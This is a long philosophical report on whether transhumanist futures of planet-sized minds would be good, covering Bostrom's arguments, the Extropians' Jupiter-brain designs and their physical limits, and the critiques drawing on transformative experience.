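# Would a future of planet-sized minds be good? The transhumanist case and the intuition against it

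## The question and what a planet-sized mind would be

Transhumanism is the view that it would be good to use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human health, lifespan, intellect and feeling. In its most ambitious versions, humanity's distant descendants are minds that run on computers as massive as a planet, live for ages, and think and feel things no human could follow. Supporters hope for such a future. Many other people think it would be a loss, even if the change were safe and freely chosen by everyone, and life afterwards were pleasant. Human limits, including mortality, seem to them to be part of what makes life worth having. This report calls their judgement the anti-transhumanist intuition. The question is whether it reflects something of real value, and if so, how much that should weigh against what transhumanists hope to gain.

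The Extropians were among the first to argue for the transhumanist side in an organised way. They were a loose group of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who gathered in the early 1990s around an electronic mailing list and the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More co-founded. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on some of them, crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. They had views on keeping spare copies of oneself, building a country from old oil tankers and freezing one's brain at death. Several list members later became well known, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI.

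The critics have never formed a movement. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, opposes much human enhancement on broadly conservative grounds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement and objects only to the radical kind. Many more people have the intuition without a theory to support it.

### Posthumans, and five levels of objection

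Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any present human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also the ability to appreciate such things as music, humour and mathematics
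- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people

One of these is enough to make someone posthuman. Somebody who stayed vigorous to the age of 300 would qualify, even with an ordinary intellect and temperament. The capacity must exceed the best that any living person could manage, so a merely gifted or long-lived human does not qualify. A planet-sized mind easily does, but it is an extreme case, and most beings that fit the definition would be nothing like it. Bostrom's fullest illustration is a person who has just turned 170 and plays an elaborate new game with friends. He concedes that beyond that point we become less able to picture such lives. A reader could envy the 170-year-old's life and still be put off by the idea of a planet-sized mind.

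Bostrom also sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels.

| Level | Objection | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It cannot be done | Facts about what is feasible |
| 1 | It is too difficult or costly | Facts about risk, expense, medical side effects and neglected alternatives |
| 2 | It would be too bad for society | Facts about consequences such as inequality, discrimination, or conflict between humans and posthumans |
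| 3 | Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives | A judgement of value that compares the two kinds of life |
| 4 | We could not benefit | Reasons tied to who we are: even if posthuman lives were as good or better, it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans |

He confines his paper to levels 3 and 4. The anti-transhumanist intuition belongs there too, since it remains even if we assume that the change is feasible, safe and affordable. A person who says the project would go horribly wrong has a serious objection, perhaps the most important one in practice, but it is an objection to the attempt and leaves open whether success would be worth having. Level 2 is harder to exclude completely. Whether posthumans would live beside humans or displace them is partly a question about social consequences, and it affects what sort of future people have in mind when they call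 it a loss.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments on both sides tend to slide between these statements:

- *The claim about lives:* some posthuman lives would be good for those who live them.
- *The claim about becoming:* it would be good for us to become posthuman.
- *The claim about the world:* a world of posthumans would be better than a human one.

Bostrom defends the claims about lives and about becoming, both in deliberately weak forms. He defines a mode of being as a set of capacities and general conditions of life that many different lives could share. He holds that some possible posthuman modes of being would be very good and others would be wretched, as some human ones are. On becoming, he holds that for most people now alive, there is some posthuman mode of being that *could* be good for them to take up. He does not argue for the claim about the world. He considers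 only well-being, meaning how well a life goes for whoever lives it, and expressly leaves aside wider assessments that include diversity, equality or fairness.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A life might be splendid for the creature that lives it but no benefit to me, if the creature at the end of the process would no longer be me. A planet full of newly made and very happy minds might, by some measures, be a better world than ours even if no existing human had gained anything from it. The roboticist Hans Moravec passed over this distinction in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or else transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". Which of the two happens matters a good deal to the humans concerned. Everyone could also gain while the world loses something. Every family in a mountain village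 may do better by moving to the city, but the village and its dialect still die out.

People who voice the anti-transhumanist intuition are mostly denying the claim about the world, and sometimes the claim about becoming, so proof that posthumans would enjoy themselves does not answer their objection. Likewise, showing that no human could survive the change does not refute the claim about lives.

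### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

Writers imagined planetary minds well before computers existed, and people have found the idea repellent for about as long. Moynihan, in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, describes a 1912 novel by Gaston de Pawlowski in which the global flow of trade and machinery merges into a single organism that uses people as its cells. In 1930 a London company staged *Brain*, a play by the self-taught writer Lionel Britton, about an artificial brain that humanity builds in the Sahara. It outgrows the desert and takes over all the world's thinking. Britton, a socialist with Stalinist sympathies, welcomed this prospect, but most of the critics were appalled. In his novels of the same decade, Olaf Stapledon imagined whole worlds becoming one consciousness, and Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, guessed that he was the first author to suggest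 a planet-sized mind. Pawlowski's novel is earlier, though its organism is not conscious.

The modern version, with computers in place of telepathy or trade, comes from the Extropians' mailing list, where the name "Jupiter brain" caught on in the early 1990s. List members disagree about whose idea it was. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who was then a student, traced it to Keith Henson, an engineer and space activist who had proposed turning the mass of Jupiter into computers on which to run versions of himself. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, gave the credit, "most probably", to another member, Perry Metzger. Both were recalling events from some years earlier. Henson's planet of computers was to hold many separate copies of him rather than a single planet-sized mind.

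Robert Bradbury thought the Jupiter brain was a poor design. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), he pointed out that a body of Jupiter's size would melt if it used a star's whole output, and that if it were at all solid, it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior. His alternative built on the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 suggestion that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of orbiting objects to catch the light. Bradbury proposed several swarms, one outside another. The innermost computes with starlight and gives off waste heat, the next runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outward. He took the principle partly from microbiology, in which one organism lives on what another excretes. He called the design a Matrioshka brain, after the nesting Russian dolls.

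Sandberg worked through the physics of planet-sized minds in a long paper, *Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains*, which Hanson (1999) announced to the list in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*. One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of diamond-like material. Only the outermost 1.35 kilometres holds the processors and memory. Optical cables connecting different parts of this layer fill nearly all the rest.

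### Size against speed

The cabling is there because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Dividing a body's diameter by that speed gives the shortest time a signal could take to cross from one side to the other. Multiplying that time by how many times faster the mind runs than a human brain gives how long the wait would feel.

| | Diameter | Light crosses in | Wait as felt at 10,000 times human speed | Wait as felt at 1,000,000 times human speed |
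|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 7 minutes | nearly 12 hours |
| Jupiter | 140,000 km | about half a second | 78 minutes | more than 5 days |

The million-fold speed-up is a common figure in this literature. Bostrom used it in his reply to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), writing that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of his later book, describes components ten million times faster than neurons. At a million-fold speed-up, a computer copy of a human brain would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a single working day, according to the passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). In a planet-sized mind running at that pace, a signal from one hemisphere would take the equivalent of half a day to reach the other, so it is hard to see how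 the two could share a train of thought.

A slower mind avoids this problem. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* Sandberg compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time one local processing step takes. In the human brain, signals take between a few milliseconds and about 100, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is between 0.1 and 10. For an Earth-sized computer to keep the ratio near one, each step must last about 0.04 seconds, which gives 25 steps a second. That is slower than a neuron's maximum firing rate but within the range of ordinary brain activity. An Earth-sized mind could therefore be about as integrated as a human one if it thought at roughly a human pace. To run a million times faster at the same ratio, it would have to be a million times smaller in diameter, or about 13 metres across.

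Heat pushes in the same direction. The heat a sphere produces grows with its volume, but it can radiate heat only from its surface. If every cubic metre gives off P watts and the surface is at temperature T, the two balance when

(4/3)πR³ × P = 4πR² × σT⁴, and so R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is a physical constant. Sandberg sets T at 3,600 kelvin, about the point at which molecular matter melts. A sphere packed with processors that give off 100 watts per cubic centimetre could then have a radius of only 29 centimetres. With the heat output of brain tissue, some 14,000 watts per cubic metre, the limit is 2 kilometres. A planet would have to make do with between 1 and 10 watts per cubic metre. Pumped coolant relaxes the limit, at the price of space and longer delays. Another way out is reversible computing, a method that avoids most of the energy cost of erasing information and that becomes more frugal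 the slower it runs: at 3 per cent of full speed the heat falls about a thousandfold. Sandberg concludes that a planet-sized system would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of passive storage.

Henson came to see no future for Matrioshka brains, or even for brains the size of the Moon. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he argued that people who could speed up their minds would race to do so, because quick wits are attractive. At a million times human speed, he wrote, a community that wanted to talk without awkward pauses would have to fit within 300 metres. He pictured 28 million uploads, people whose minds have been moved from brains into computers, living in a sphere of that width on the deep ocean floor, where cold water would carry off the heat. Each further tenfold gain in speed would cut the population to a hundredth. The argument depends heavily on the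 race, because nothing in the physics stops minds that are content to think slowly from being large.

### One mind or many

When a reader asked Sandberg what a Jupiter brain was, he replied that people usually imagine a gigantic computer running software minds, perhaps "a single gigantic intellect" or "a society of minds living in virtual realities". He added that it need not resemble a brain, but the name had stuck.

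The Extropians had argued about this in 1998. Hanson pointed out that one Jupiter brain should be compared with whatever else the same matter could make. Jupiter weighs about 10³⁰ grams, so the alternative might be 10³⁰ posthumans of a gram each. A member who signed himself den Otter preferred the single brain because it could decide alone, while the tiny posthumans would have to cooperate flawlessly. Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think with a brain that light takes nearly a second to cross, though the true figure for Jupiter is about half that. He thought such a machine would be useful mainly for running trillions of uploads in one shared reality. Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, suggested a compromise in which a small "essential self" would occupy a fraction of the planet, and the rest would serve as backup and as a sort of unconscious that handled slow jobs.

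Much of the physics favours something between a single mind and a civilisation. Sandberg describes a hierarchy of small, fast subsystems, each synchronised internally, that exchange messages with one another on slower timescales. The outside universe might then seem to move at a comfortable speed to the whole but seem frozen to the subsystems. Whether to call this one mind or a civilisation is partly a matter of how much the parts share and how quickly. Yudkowsky's *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains* (1999) extends the idea to Jupiter brains that talk to one another inside a larger brain, which might itself sit inside an even larger one.

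The anti-transhumanist intuition is probably strongest against the solitary giant, and some of the Extropians shared it here. In his message to the same 1998 discussion, Christophe Delriviere wrote that a Jupiter brain with only one identity "is really alone", and he counted dealings with other people among the joys of existence. Friendship, love, teaching and argument all need someone else. Delriviere also doubted that our region of the universe held enough matter for a rich society of such giants. Rik van Riel raised a related worry when he said he could not see what such a huge brain would find to think about, and Sandberg (1999) took up the exchange in *Re: Bioastronomy*.

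The trouble with Britton's world-brain is that the people in it have fused into components and may no longer be people. Pawlowski's organism is worse, because its people have given up their independence to something that feels nothing and so gets no benefit from it. Transhumanists don't need to defend that outcome. The question of whether a future of planet-sized minds would be good is about minds that have experiences, and the dispute is only interesting on that assumption.

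Grant's trillions of uploads, by contrast, are separate people with friends, quarrels and presumably politics. They may be no more intelligent than we are, in which case the planet houses many minds but none of them is planet-sized, and its inhabitants might count as posthuman only because they stay healthy for so long. Someone who is repelled by a single planet-sized mind but could accept Grant's version is objecting to loneliness or to the loss of separate persons, which is not an objection to long life or great intelligence. If Grant's version repels them too, they must have a different reason, perhaps that its people have no bodies of flesh or that they need never die.

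## The argument that greater capacities make better lives

Plenty of people who dislike the idea of a planet-sized mind would still like a better memory and a few more decades of good health. Bostrom builds his case on ordinary wishes of this kind. He regards the case as conservative, because he thinks that anyone who rejects it would also have to reject much of what people already believe about medicine and education. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

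1. People already go to great trouble to get more health, more understanding and a better emotional life.
2. Those who have the most of a capacity are the best judges of whether having still more would be good.
3. Those people generally want more.
4. Nothing suggests that the benefit stops at the highest level any human has reached.

It follows, he thinks, that some lives with posthuman capacities would probably be very good for whoever lived them.

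Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that people value staying alive, thinking clearly and feeling calm. Drivers pay for air bags, and employers must pay extra to fill dangerous jobs. Economists use such choices to estimate how much people will pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 workers would each accept $700 less to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they are paying $7 million to prevent one death on average. That is about the median American figure in a review that Bostrom cites. People also drink coffee to think more clearly and take up meditation hoping to become calmer.

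None of this shows that anyone wants to be posthuman. Perhaps everyone would like to be slightly cleverer but nobody would like to be vastly cleverer. Bostrom admits that this is possible, so the rest of the argument has to show how wanting a slight increase could lead to wanting a vast one.

### What very old people want

John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Bostrom applies this idea to age, arguing that a 90-year-old with a sound mind is better placed to say whether another year is worth having than she was at 20 or 40. Similarly, many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Many members of the public tell pollsters they would like to live to between 85 and 90, but Bostrom gives such answers little weight, partly because the elderly know more about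 the matter.

Bostrom's main evidence about the very old comes from *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998), for which Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients aged 80 to 98 at four American medical centres. They asked each patient to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. Bostrom reports that 40.8 per cent would not give up any time for excellent health, and another 27.8 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. On average, the patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health, although only 31 per cent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. But 6 per cent would have preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year in their current health.

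Tsevat and colleagues also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients, mostly spouses and adult children, to guess the patients' answers. A fifth of them guessed that the patient would give up at least three months more than the patient would, but the average error was under three weeks. This gives the second premise some support, since even close relatives tended to underestimate how much these patients wanted to go on living.

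The sample leaves out many of the people with most reason to answer differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, it excluded patients admitted to a hospice or to psychiatric care, and everyone had to be well enough for an interview. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, found that a broader, national sample of older Americans equated ten years in imperfect health with 6.86 years in perfect health. They would have given up nearly a third of the time, while the hospital patients would have given up less than a fifth. The comparison is rough because the two groups were thinking about different stretches of time. Arnesen and Norheim (2003), in *Quantifying quality of life for economic analysis*, also question the method, arguing that length and quality of life are too closely connected for a hypothetical trade between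 them to reveal what people really prefer. Bostrom cites their critique himself, and concedes that if the fear of death is irrational, people who are close to death may be worse judges than the young.

Even if we accept the figures as they stand, the patients were deciding about only one year, at ages that humans already reach. The figures therefore show at most that the majority of very old people who can answer the question still value their lives highly. That is fair evidence that longer lives would be good, particularly healthy ones, but it is not evidence about larger minds.

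### Whether talented people want more talent

For cognition, Bostrom relies on his own impressions. Gifted people seem to him at least as keen to improve as everyone else, and usually keener. A small improvement in musical ability does not seem to mean less to a fine musician than to a bad one, whereas a hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a poor person.

Fine musicians may want to keep improving because it brings them more money and applause. To set this aside, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He expects that those with the most ability would still work at least as hard to develop it. But they may have become so able because they cared so much to begin with. In that case, their appetite for more reflects their temperament and does not show that they have discovered something the rest of us have missed. He raises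 this problem in a footnote but does not answer it. It is also possible that musicians love the process of improving, which is different from wanting to have an enormous ability.

Some evidence suggests that most people want only moderate amounts of goods such as intelligence. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world*, asked thousands of people in many countries to choose their ideal level of various goods, with no practical limits. For intelligence, the average choice was an IQ of about 130, which The Swaddle's *Global Study Finds Most People's Ideal Life Is a Happy Medium* describes as "smart, but not genius". A defender of the best-judge argument can reply that most of these people have never had an IQ of 130, so they are poor judges of what lies beyond it. That reply is fair, but it means overruling the preferences of ordinary people, which the argument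 began by appealing to.

Emotion is the hardest of the three capacities to fit into the argument. We can agree that curing suicidal depression improves someone's emotional life, but beyond such cases there is no agreed scale, and what counts as an improvement depends on the values one already has. Bostrom does not claim to have found expert judges of emotion. He only suggests that there may be valuable feelings no human brain can produce, just as small children cannot understand romantic love, and that an experience intense enough to overwhelm a human might be merely "spicy" to a posthuman.

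### The tribe in the valley

Bostrom's second argument does not depend on what anyone wants. Far more modes of being would be open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with present human capacities, because a posthuman could live through more kinds of life, think more thoughts and feel more emotions. Bostrom sees no reason, apart from a lack of imagination, to suppose that the modes open to humans already include all the best ones.

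He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. One day a sage comes down from the ridge and describes the plains, lakes, forests and sea he saw stretching to the horizon. The tribe has not explored any of it, but they could reasonably suppose that so much land holds resources of great value.

Anyone who rejects this argument completely has to believe that the best ways to exist all lie within the range that evolution happened to give our species. That would be a remarkable coincidence, unless what is good for us depends on the kind of creature we are.

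However, the size of P supports less than it may seem to. Suppose a posthuman could choose to live in any way that a human can, so that P contains all of H. Then the best life in P must be at least as good as the best in H, but the worst must also be at least as bad as the worst in H. Nor does the size of P show how common good lives are within it. The universe, for example, is much larger than the Earth, but almost all of it would kill us. The tribe is in a better position to judge than we are, because the sage has seen the lakes and forests, and the tribe knows from its own valley what water and timber are good for.

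Bostrom can accept all of this, since his claim is only about *some* posthuman modes of being. He calls his case "defeasible", meaning that further information or better reasoning could overturn it, and suggests that a critic might try to find some mistake that very old people make when they judge that another healthy year would be good for them. He also assumes a society of posthumans that suits its members about as well as ours suits us. When someone objects that a lone posthuman would have no equals for company, he replies that there need not be only one. This is a reasonable answer for his purposes, but his argument therefore doesn't support creating a single planet-sized mind with nobody to talk to.

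### From somewhat more to planet-sized

Most of Bostrom's evidence is about small improvements, and a planet-sized mind would be an enormous one. Bostrom says it would be hard to determine whether each further gain in capacity is worth more than the last, less, or the same. This hardly matters for his own thesis, as long as greater capacities keep bringing benefits for some way past the human range, but the case for planet-sized minds depends heavily on how quickly those benefits shrink as capacities grow.

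A crude calculation shows why. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and the Earth about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so it takes about 82 doublings to get from one to the other. Suppose that the first doubling improves a life by an amount b. If every later doubling adds the same amount, the planet-sized mind gains 82b. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the total is

b + b/2 + b/4 + … < 2b,

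and the first ten doublings provide 99.9 per cent of it. A brain of about 1.4 tonnes would then be practically as well off as one with the mass of the Earth. Almost all of the planet would do nothing for the mind's well-being, and it would be far better to make a great many smaller minds from the same matter, as Hanson suggested to the Extropians. Real capacities would not grow in step with mass, but the point does not depend on that. The evidence about old people and musicians fits both patterns equally well.

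Capacities can also conflict, and a posthuman could be brilliant but joyless. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) gives the example of the Borg, villains in *Star Trek* whose collective gains great intellectual and technical power by suppressing its members' ability to reflect and act for themselves. A planet-sized mind would face a similar trade-off between speed and unity, because signals take time to cross it.

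Bostrom discusses a version of this problem for happiness. Humans who feel too much bliss for too long may become manic and lose touch with reality. He thinks that differently constructed minds might avoid this, perhaps by responding to degrees of pleasure as we respond to pleasure and pain. He also points out that capacities can strengthen each other, since a long life is worth more to someone with the intellect to find new interests and the temperament to enjoy them. He also answers the worry that human culture would bore such a mind. Someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and someone who finds old problems too easy can take on harder ones. These replies are convincing for the 170-year-old in his story, but we can only guess whether they hold for a mind 82 doublings away.

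Greater capacities make worse evils possible as well as greater goods. A being that can feel more joy than any human may also be able to feel more pain, and one that lives very long can suffer for longer. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Roden discusses, trading between software agents becomes too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up. The new economy replaces people's inner lives with records of transactions and dismantles inhabited planets for more productive uses.

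Some object that great potential makes great failure possible. Bostrom replies that we don't regret a talented child's birth just because she might waste her talent. That is true, but we know from long experience roughly how talented children turn out. We have no such experience with planet-sized minds, and Bostrom assumes that their society would suit them, which rules out many of the ways things could go wrong. His argument is stronger for long life. Someone with a posthuman healthspan could still choose to die at 80, so the capacity only adds an option. It is less clear that someone with a vast intellect could give it up, or would still want to.

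### Whether our ethics reaches that far

Some critics doubt that we can judge such lives at all. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that our moral judgements become less certain as civilisations move away from the human pattern, until our ethics is "incommensurate" with theirs. He writes that the murder of an individual is "not even a sneeze" to a planetary mind, and neither is the murder of a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. We might as well, he argues, apply our ethics to lions. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether a future's inhabitants could still appreciate Shakespeare and whether their lives would still have something in common with the plays.

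The murder example shows less than Hoel wants. Murder is wrong largely because it deprives someone of their future. Destroying one of a thousand identical copies a moment after its creation might not deprive anyone of much. If so, our ethics still applies, but it has different implications because the facts are different, just as it permits cutting someone's hair but forbids cutting off their hand.

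Hoel still makes moral judgements about inhuman futures himself. He fears that if human brains merged into a group mind, its members would have no consciousness of their own, just as single neurons have none, and he says this might resemble "the murder of billions". This is a serious objection to one way of making a planetary mind. But if he is right that we can't judge inhuman futures, he can't call them horrible either. He could say at most that we have no reason to aim for something we can't evaluate. His test is also less strict than his rhetoric, since he accepts that people who had abolished disease and even death might still find Shakespeare relevant, and many of them would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition.

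Roden, a philosopher, has a more careful version of the doubt. He thinks we ought to assess the results of our technology, including any posthumans it may lead to. But posthumans might differ from us so much that we couldn't assess them fairly, and it would be irresponsible simply to ignore them. He calls this the posthuman impasse. One possibility he describes poses a particular problem for Bostrom's focus on well-being. A mind made of many linked units might have experiences but no sense of being a self, and so could be unable to experience itself as having a life that goes well or badly. A planet-sized mind might be like this, since it might well consist of loosely connected parts.

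Roden thinks posthumans could in principle be evaluated. He rejects a fixed human essence that would permanently limit what we can understand, and he imagines intermediate beings who could think in both human and posthuman ways. But he believes the morally important features of posthumans would emerge only as posthumans developed, so nobody could work them out beforehand. He concludes that we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, because we can assess them only once they exist.

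This seems a rash way to satisfy one's curiosity if the results can't be undone. Roden replies to calls for precaution that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including the decision to give a technology up. A more moderate rule would require some evidence of harm, which he expects to appear only when the technology is nearly ready. This is a good argument against banning early research, but a much weaker one for taking the final step, because by then there may be evidence of harm.

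### Choosing what one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul comes to a similar problem by thinking about individual choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that she calls an experience transformative if it both teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and changes such things as their core preferences and goals. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. To choose rationally, you would need to know how good it is to be one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* describes her argument that you can't know this without having vampire experiences, which no human can have.

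Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They argue that a choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she has enough information about the outcome. She can't get that information about a transformative experience until she has had it, and some enhancements would be transformative, so in some cases nobody could rationally choose to be enhanced. Their examples include having an IQ of 500 and joining a hive mind. People who have lost a limb can tell others what it is like, but nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. Testimony doesn't always prepare people, either. Astronauts who see the Earth from space often describe a profound change of outlook, even though earlier astronauts have reported it. After returning from the Moon, Buzz Aldrin found that he had "no sense of calling", and he struggled with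 alcoholism for years.

One reply is that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that it will change what they care about. Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that this is reasonable because our present values already include some openness to changing them. But he doesn't think this fully answers the worry about radical enhancement. Someone who wants to be a doctor can talk to doctors, but nobody has yet been radically enhanced. The choice is therefore "doubly unknown", both because it would transform us and because no one has observed such a transformation.

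Someone might also choose enhancement to find out what it is like. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that this could be rational but point out that transhumanists seldom give it as their reason. They also consider the objection that staying human is also a choice made in ignorance, since we don't know what we are giving up. They answer that we know what our present life is like, so we can rationally choose to keep it. This seems right, within limits. The tribe can reasonably stay in a valley it knows and likes, though it has no grounds for thinking the valley is the best place to live.

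Critics of enhancement face the same ignorance. According to Lyreskog and McKeown, Agar holds that experiences far outside the normal human range would be less valuable to us than the ones they replaced, because we would be less able to engage with them. If we can't imagine those experiences, it is hard to see how he could be confident of that. The best-judge argument is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on a trend among people who already have more of a capacity than others, and doesn't require imagining a posthuman life. Its weakness is that the trend may not continue.

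### Judges who would approve of anything

Value may not depend on what we can imagine now. Bostrom describes a dispositional theory of value, according to which

Something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it.

On this theory, a member of the tribe who cannot picture the sea may still be right that it would be valuable to him, because that depends on how he would respond once he knew it. So there can be a fact about whether a posthuman life would be good for us, even if we are in no position to know it. This is a good answer to Hoel, though Bostrom's argument does not depend on the theory. He notes that the people he treats as the best available judges fall well short of the theory's standard and might change their minds if they knew more.

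But being perfectly acquainted with the life of a planet-sized mind may require becoming one, or something close to it, and that could change the values one would use to judge that life. Blackford reports that Agar often points out that a person might choose badly by the standards they had at the time, and later be glad of it because their standards had changed. Suppose a treatment made everyone who took it delighted to have taken it. Everyone with experience of it would recommend it, but their approval would be worthless as evidence because they would have given it whatever else the treatment had done to them. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision should consider only the preferences we have beforehand, or also those we would have later. The dispositional theory does not settle this unless we add a rule about which changes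 of value to allow.

The hospital patients' answers raise a mild form of the same doubt. Joel Tsevat, who led the study, told the Los Angeles Times that he suspected the patients had adapted, as people do to conditions they once thought unbearable. They may have learned that such a life is better than it looks from outside, or they may have lowered their expectations. We have some way to tell which, because they remember being healthy and can explain their answers in terms younger people understand. Six per cent of them gave the opposite answer, so adaptation does not make everyone content.

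Posthumans could be useful witnesses under similar conditions. They would need to remember their earlier lives and still be able to enjoy some of what they used to enjoy. It would also help if they could go back, and if some of them did. Blackford recommends starting with moderate enhancements and pausing along the way to assess the results, which would produce witnesses of this kind. Small steps would not remove the problem entirely, because transformations can build up gradually, as Carel and Kidd point out in *Expanding transformative experience* (2019). A series of changes that each seem harmless could lead to values that would have appalled the person who began. But at every stage, people could question those who had gone slightly further and decide whether to follow.

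## The comparison with growing up

Growing up changes a person's mind and character enormously, and few adults wish it had never happened. Bostrom suggests that becoming posthuman could continue this process. He points out that you have far greater mental powers than you had as an infant, and your emotions have developed too, though you have lost some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. We don't think this was bad for you, and we consider it a misfortune when a child fails to develop the normal capacities of an adult. Bostrom asks why it would then be bad for an adult to keep developing until she was posthuman. He argues that if people normally did so, we would consider it a misfortune when someone didn't.

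Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord make the same comparison more cautiously in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They discuss the view that morality is about benefiting people who exist already or will exist anyway. Very large enhancements raise a problem on that view, because they might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. But children's minds also change profoundly, and we don't think it is bad for them to grow up. Similarly, Bostrom and Ord write, it "might be good" for adults to keep growing intellectually, even if they end up as "rather different kinds of persons".

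Set out in steps, this growth analogy runs:

1. A child who grows up gains much greater capacities, loses some old ones, and comes to care about things she could not have understood beforehand.
2. Growing up is good for her all the same.
3. Becoming posthuman would change an adult in the same ways, and nothing else about it would make it bad.
4. So becoming posthuman could be good for an adult.

The argument takes for granted that the adult survives the change, as the child does, which is a separate question.

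The comparison works best as a defence against objections to becoming posthuman. Children change a great deal as they grow up, and they stop enjoying much of what they used to enjoy. Anyone who says that becoming posthuman must be bad for those reasons must therefore either condemn growing up or find a more specific objection. Using the comparison to show that becoming posthuman would be good is harder, because that also requires that nothing else about the change would make it bad, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

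### Why the comparison persuades people

The growth analogy suggests that a planet-sized mind might be one of us, much later on, rather than the alien replacement people tend to picture. Bostrom tells his story of becoming posthuman in this spirit. It begins with a minor knee complaint that clears up and a better memory for names. Then you give up four hours of television a day and take up the saxophone in a jazz band. You reach your 170th birthday only after a series of changes that most people would welcome.

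The analogy also explains why we can't see the appeal in advance. A small child who concluded that romantic love was pointless would be wrong, even if she had reasoned sensibly from what she knew. But children also see no appeal in adult activities that have none, such as filing tax returns. We would expect to be unmoved by posthuman life if it were wonderful but beyond our understanding, and also if it had nothing to offer us. So our failure to see its appeal is weak evidence against it, but isn't evidence in its favour.

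Bostrom's remark about misfortune also proves less than it seems to. If humans normally grew wings at 30, a wingless 40-year-old would be unlucky, partly because her friends could all fly and buildings would be designed for people who can. It doesn't follow that we are unlucky now. Similarly, we pity a child who can't grow up partly because everyone else leaves her behind. Flying might still be delightful, though, and Bostrom's thesis requires only a benefit of that kind.

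### Where a child's growth leads

Parents can tell a nervous ten-year-old how she will change and roughly when the changes will stop, because billions of people have grown up before her, but nobody can tell an adult where posthuman growth would stop. A newborn's brain weighs about a quarter as much as an adult's, so it doubles twice as a child grows up. Measured crudely by weight, a planet-sized mind is another 82 doublings away. The success of the first two doublings is some evidence about the next two, but almost none about the eightieth. Bostrom and Ord concede a similar limit in their test for status quo bias, which is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large.

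A critic might say that growing up is good for a child because it completes what she already is, but that a human would not benefit from becoming a posthuman, just as a clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron. Bostrom replies that a clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she cares about, or would care about under certain conditions. This may include things that no human has ever done.

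That is a good reply about value, but there is also a practical difficulty. An adult human may have no more means of growing into such a mind than a clover has of becoming a rhododendron. Yudkowsky, himself a transhumanist, has argued that growing beyond human adulthood would be about as hard as designing a new intelligent species, and perhaps harder, because the work would have to start from an existing design. Evolution tested the human brain over thousands of generations, but only within a narrow range of conditions. Each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one can disrupt the rest.

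His main example, which he takes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, is Williams syndrome, a condition caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with it are often fluent talkers and extremely sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers, but some never learn basic arithmetic. In Deacon's account, the back of the cortex is unusually small while the front is of normal size, so signals from the front have too much influence. Williams syndrome suggests that enlarging the frontal cortex further could go wrong in ways nobody would guess, even though our ancestors became human partly through its growth.

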